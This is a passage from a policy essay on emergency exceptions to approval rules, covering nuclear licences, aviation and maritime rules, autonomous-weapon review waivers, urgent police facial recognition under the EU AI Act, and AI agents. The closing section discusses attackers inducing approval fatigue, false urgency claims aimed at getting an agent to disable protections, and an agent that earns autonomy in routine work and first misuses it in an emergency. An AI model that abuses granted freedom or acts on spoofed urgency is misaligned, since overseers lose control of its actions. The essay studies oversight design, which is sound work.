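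The regulator prefers to change the licence. It normally allows 30 days for public comment, but it can shorten the notice in "exigent" circumstances, or skip prior notice if a delay would force the plant to shut down or reduce power. If there isn't time even for that, the company can ask for enforcement discretion, an agreement by the regulator not to enforce a particular limit, rarely for more than five days.

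The company must show that it understands the cause, could not reasonably have avoided the problem and will take measures to offset the risk, such as posting a fire watch or stopping other maintenance. A regional administrator decides, with the agreement of managers at headquarters, usually after a recorded conference call. The company must put its oral request in writing within two working days. The regulator estimates that the paperwork takes 85 hours on average.

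The guide also includes a calculation:

*added chance of core damage = (damage rate with the fault − normal damage rate) × time*

Suppose the normal rate is 1 in 100,000 a year and the broken pump raises it to 4 in 100,000. Over five days, the added chance is 0.00003 × 5/365, or about 4 in 10 million. The guide value is 5 in 10 million, so the request would fall within it. Seven days would add about 6 in 10 million and exceed it. The regulator treats the value as guidance, not a strict limit, and its staff estimate the risk themselves as well as considering the company's estimate.

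The company must keep to its licence while the officials deliberate. If they haven't answered when the three days run out, it has to start shutting down. Under paragraph (x), by contrast, the crew can act before the regulator knows anything. The difference is reasonable because the plant with the broken pump can still reach a safe stop, though getting there carries some risk.

The guide is also meant to stop exceptions from becoming routine, as they did at the FBI and the Norwegian hospital. The regulator won't grant discretion for planned maintenance, after a violation has occurred, or to let a plant exceed a safety limit. A company that could have applied for a licence change can't wait until discretion is the only option left. Even when the regulator grants a request, it may penalise the company for whatever caused the problem.

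### Do pilots and ships' masters need anyone's approval?

American pilots have much more freedom. Under section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules, the pilot in command may break any of the general operating rules (Part 91) as far as an emergency requires. For example, a pilot with a fire on board may exceed the usual limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet to reach a runway sooner. The pilot must send a written report only if the FAA asks for one.

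Letting pilots depart from the rules in an emergency makes sense because they can't wait for permission and they know more about the aircraft than people on the ground do. They also share the danger, which discourages needless risks. The same freedom would be harder to justify for someone supervising an aircraft from the ground, who doesn't share that danger. One weakness is that pilots have to report a departure from the rules only on request, so the FAA may never hear about one that nobody else noticed. An automated aircraft could send its log after every such departure with almost no extra work for anyone.

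Rule 2 of the international Collision Regulations gives ships a similar freedom. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its right must normally keep clear, and the other must hold its course and speed. Under Rule 2, a ship must depart from the rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. The rule also does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution that the circumstances require, so a master who follows the ordinary rule into a collision may be at fault for not departing from it.

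The reactor clause permits the company to depart from its licence but does not require it to. Rule 2 is better at countering the fear of blame, which can make people keep following a rule after it has become dangerous. But Rule 2 is difficult to program, because terms such as "special circumstances" and "the ordinary practice of seamen" depend on judgement and, unlike a temperature limit, have no measurable threshold.

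### How can a weapon avoid its review?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. These normally need a senior review on top of the usual checks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the head of policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the forces use it. The head of research must also approve it before development, and the head of acquisition before use.

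The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, including weapons that protect a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Operators must supervise these weapons, and the targets must be equipment, such as missiles, not people. The exemption is sensible when an attack leaves only seconds to respond. But the restriction on targets works only if the system identifies them correctly, as the Patriot shootings of 2003 showed.

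Breaking Defense, a news site, reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most aspects of the senior review for a type of weapon "in cases of urgent military need". The directive still requires a legal review. Because the waiver applies to the approval of a type of weapon and not of each shot, it helps commanders who want a weapon in months instead of years, but it can't help a crew with a missile approaching.

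Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole. If senior officials skip a review during development, a fault they might have found may remain in every copy of the weapon. But an army under attack may lose more lives by waiting for a useful weapon than by using one that those officials haven't reviewed. The waiver would be easier to defend if it expired after a few months unless they had completed the review.

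The public record doesn't show how the waiver has worked. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon met the criteria, as the site points out, or officials had granted waivers.

The U.S. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The expected duration gives the committees a date on which to ask whether the waiver is still needed, although it doesn't limit how long the waiver can last.

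These terms may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. The definition matters in an emergency because a system outside it can skip the directive's review without a waiver.

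### Can the police ask for permission afterwards?

The EU's AI Act generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places. Article 5 makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in certain serious crimes. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them.

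A court or an independent administrative authority must normally authorise each use in advance. In a duly justified urgent case, the police may start without authorisation, as long as they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may also postpone registering the system in an EU database, but not assessing its effects on fundamental rights.

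The argument for letting police act before getting authorisation is clearest when someone has abducted a child and may drive out of the city within minutes. Under the Act's preamble, a case is urgent only if it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain authorisation first. The police should also explain why they couldn't ask earlier.

One objection is that the police decide for themselves whether a case is urgent. At a reactor, a senior operator has to approve the departure, but the Act leaves it to national law to say how senior the police officer must be. The officers who want to use the system may therefore also judge whether they can skip the authorisation.

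Another objection is that 24 hours is far longer than the delay the police need to avoid. If a judge on call could answer in 20 minutes, the exception would save 20 minutes but allow a search to run for up to 24 hours before anyone outside the police heard of it. The limit also applies only to the request. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so the search could continue into a second day.

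A later refusal can't undo everything. Suppose cameras scan 200,000 faces in a day and wrongly match one in 10,000 to the person the police want. That produces 20 false matches, and officers may have stopped all 20 people before the authority reads the request. Deleting the data doesn't give those people their time back, or reassure someone who stayed away from a demonstration because of the cameras.

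The Act gives some protection against such errors. The police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone legally, though it is arguable whether a brief stop in the street counts as such a decision. Article 14, on human oversight, also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. A 2026 amendment postponed Article 14 and the other main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

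Some critics reject the exceptions altogether. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live use. These critics worry that cameras installed for rare emergencies can be used to watch everyone at other times, which changing the deadline wouldn't prevent.

Countries can at least reduce the other problems, because the Act allows them to pass stricter laws. A country could still let the police start looking for the child at once, but keep a judge on call, require the police to request approval within an hour, and end the search automatically if no approval came within three hours.

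Article 46 takes a similar approach to other high-risk AI systems, which normally have to pass a conformity assessment before use. In an urgent threat to life or public security, the police or a civil protection service may start using a system that hasn't finished its assessment, and request authorisation during or after use. Unlike Article 5, Article 46 doesn't set a deadline in hours for the request. A flood-rescue service might have good reason to use an unassessed program to find people on rooftops, but without a fixed deadline, an officer could put off the request until the flood is over.

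### What should an AI do in an emergency?

Recent guidance for AI in industry covers ordinary oversight in more detail than emergencies. The security agencies' joint guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology advises against letting large language models make safety decisions, but it doesn't specify how long a failsafe should wait for a person to respond.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents accepts that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. It cites a Singapore government framework that calls for approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the user's limits.

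Bengio and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which people who see too many confirmation requests start to accept them without looking. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be letting it act and stopping it when needed instead of approving each action first.

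Reversibility is a good guide when waiting is safe. In an emergency, waiting can be irreversible too:

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The action is reversible | Act, and review it later | Act at once |
| The action is irreversible | Ask a person first | No clear answer |

Dumping an overheating batch belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, because the product is permanently lost if the agent dumps the batch, and the reactor is permanently lost if it waits too long. The consensus report's principles on interruption and human oversight don't provide a rule for this case. The value-of-a-check formula gives an answer if engineers can estimate the losses, which they need to do before the emergency.

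Bengio and colleagues propose giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. That works for routine tasks, but a thousand uneventful shifts are little evidence of how an agent will behave in conditions it has never met. An agent could therefore gain its freedom in normal operation and first misuse it in an emergency. Before letting an agent skip approval in an emergency, its owner should test it in simulated emergencies rather than rely on its everyday record.

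Their principle of interruptibility applies more easily. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls the agent can't tamper with. The report describes a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing an agent's use of its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and switches the agent off only in critical cases. This could help where a full stop is dangerous, as with a driverless car in traffic, but someone must decide in advance which steps are safe for which machine.

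Anthropic's January 2026 constitution instructs its Claude models to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat such appeals as a reason to report a concern. If an AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. The constitution also advises particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

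These are good defences against fraud, since a person who wants an agent to switch off a protection has a reason to claim that there is no time to check. But people in a real emergency will say the same thing, and the constitution doesn't explain how an agent that runs equipment should tell the two apart, or what it should do if nobody answers its request for confirmation. It does tell Claude to direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, but that advice is meant for conversations, not for a controller that operates valves and pumps.

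A plant's written rules could make emergency action depend on sensor readings, as long as the person reporting the emergency can't alter the sensors. If the readings confirm that a reactor is overheating, the agent can start the cooling the designers have already approved. Otherwise it can wait for a person to confirm the report, but it should alert someone in case the sensors are wrong.
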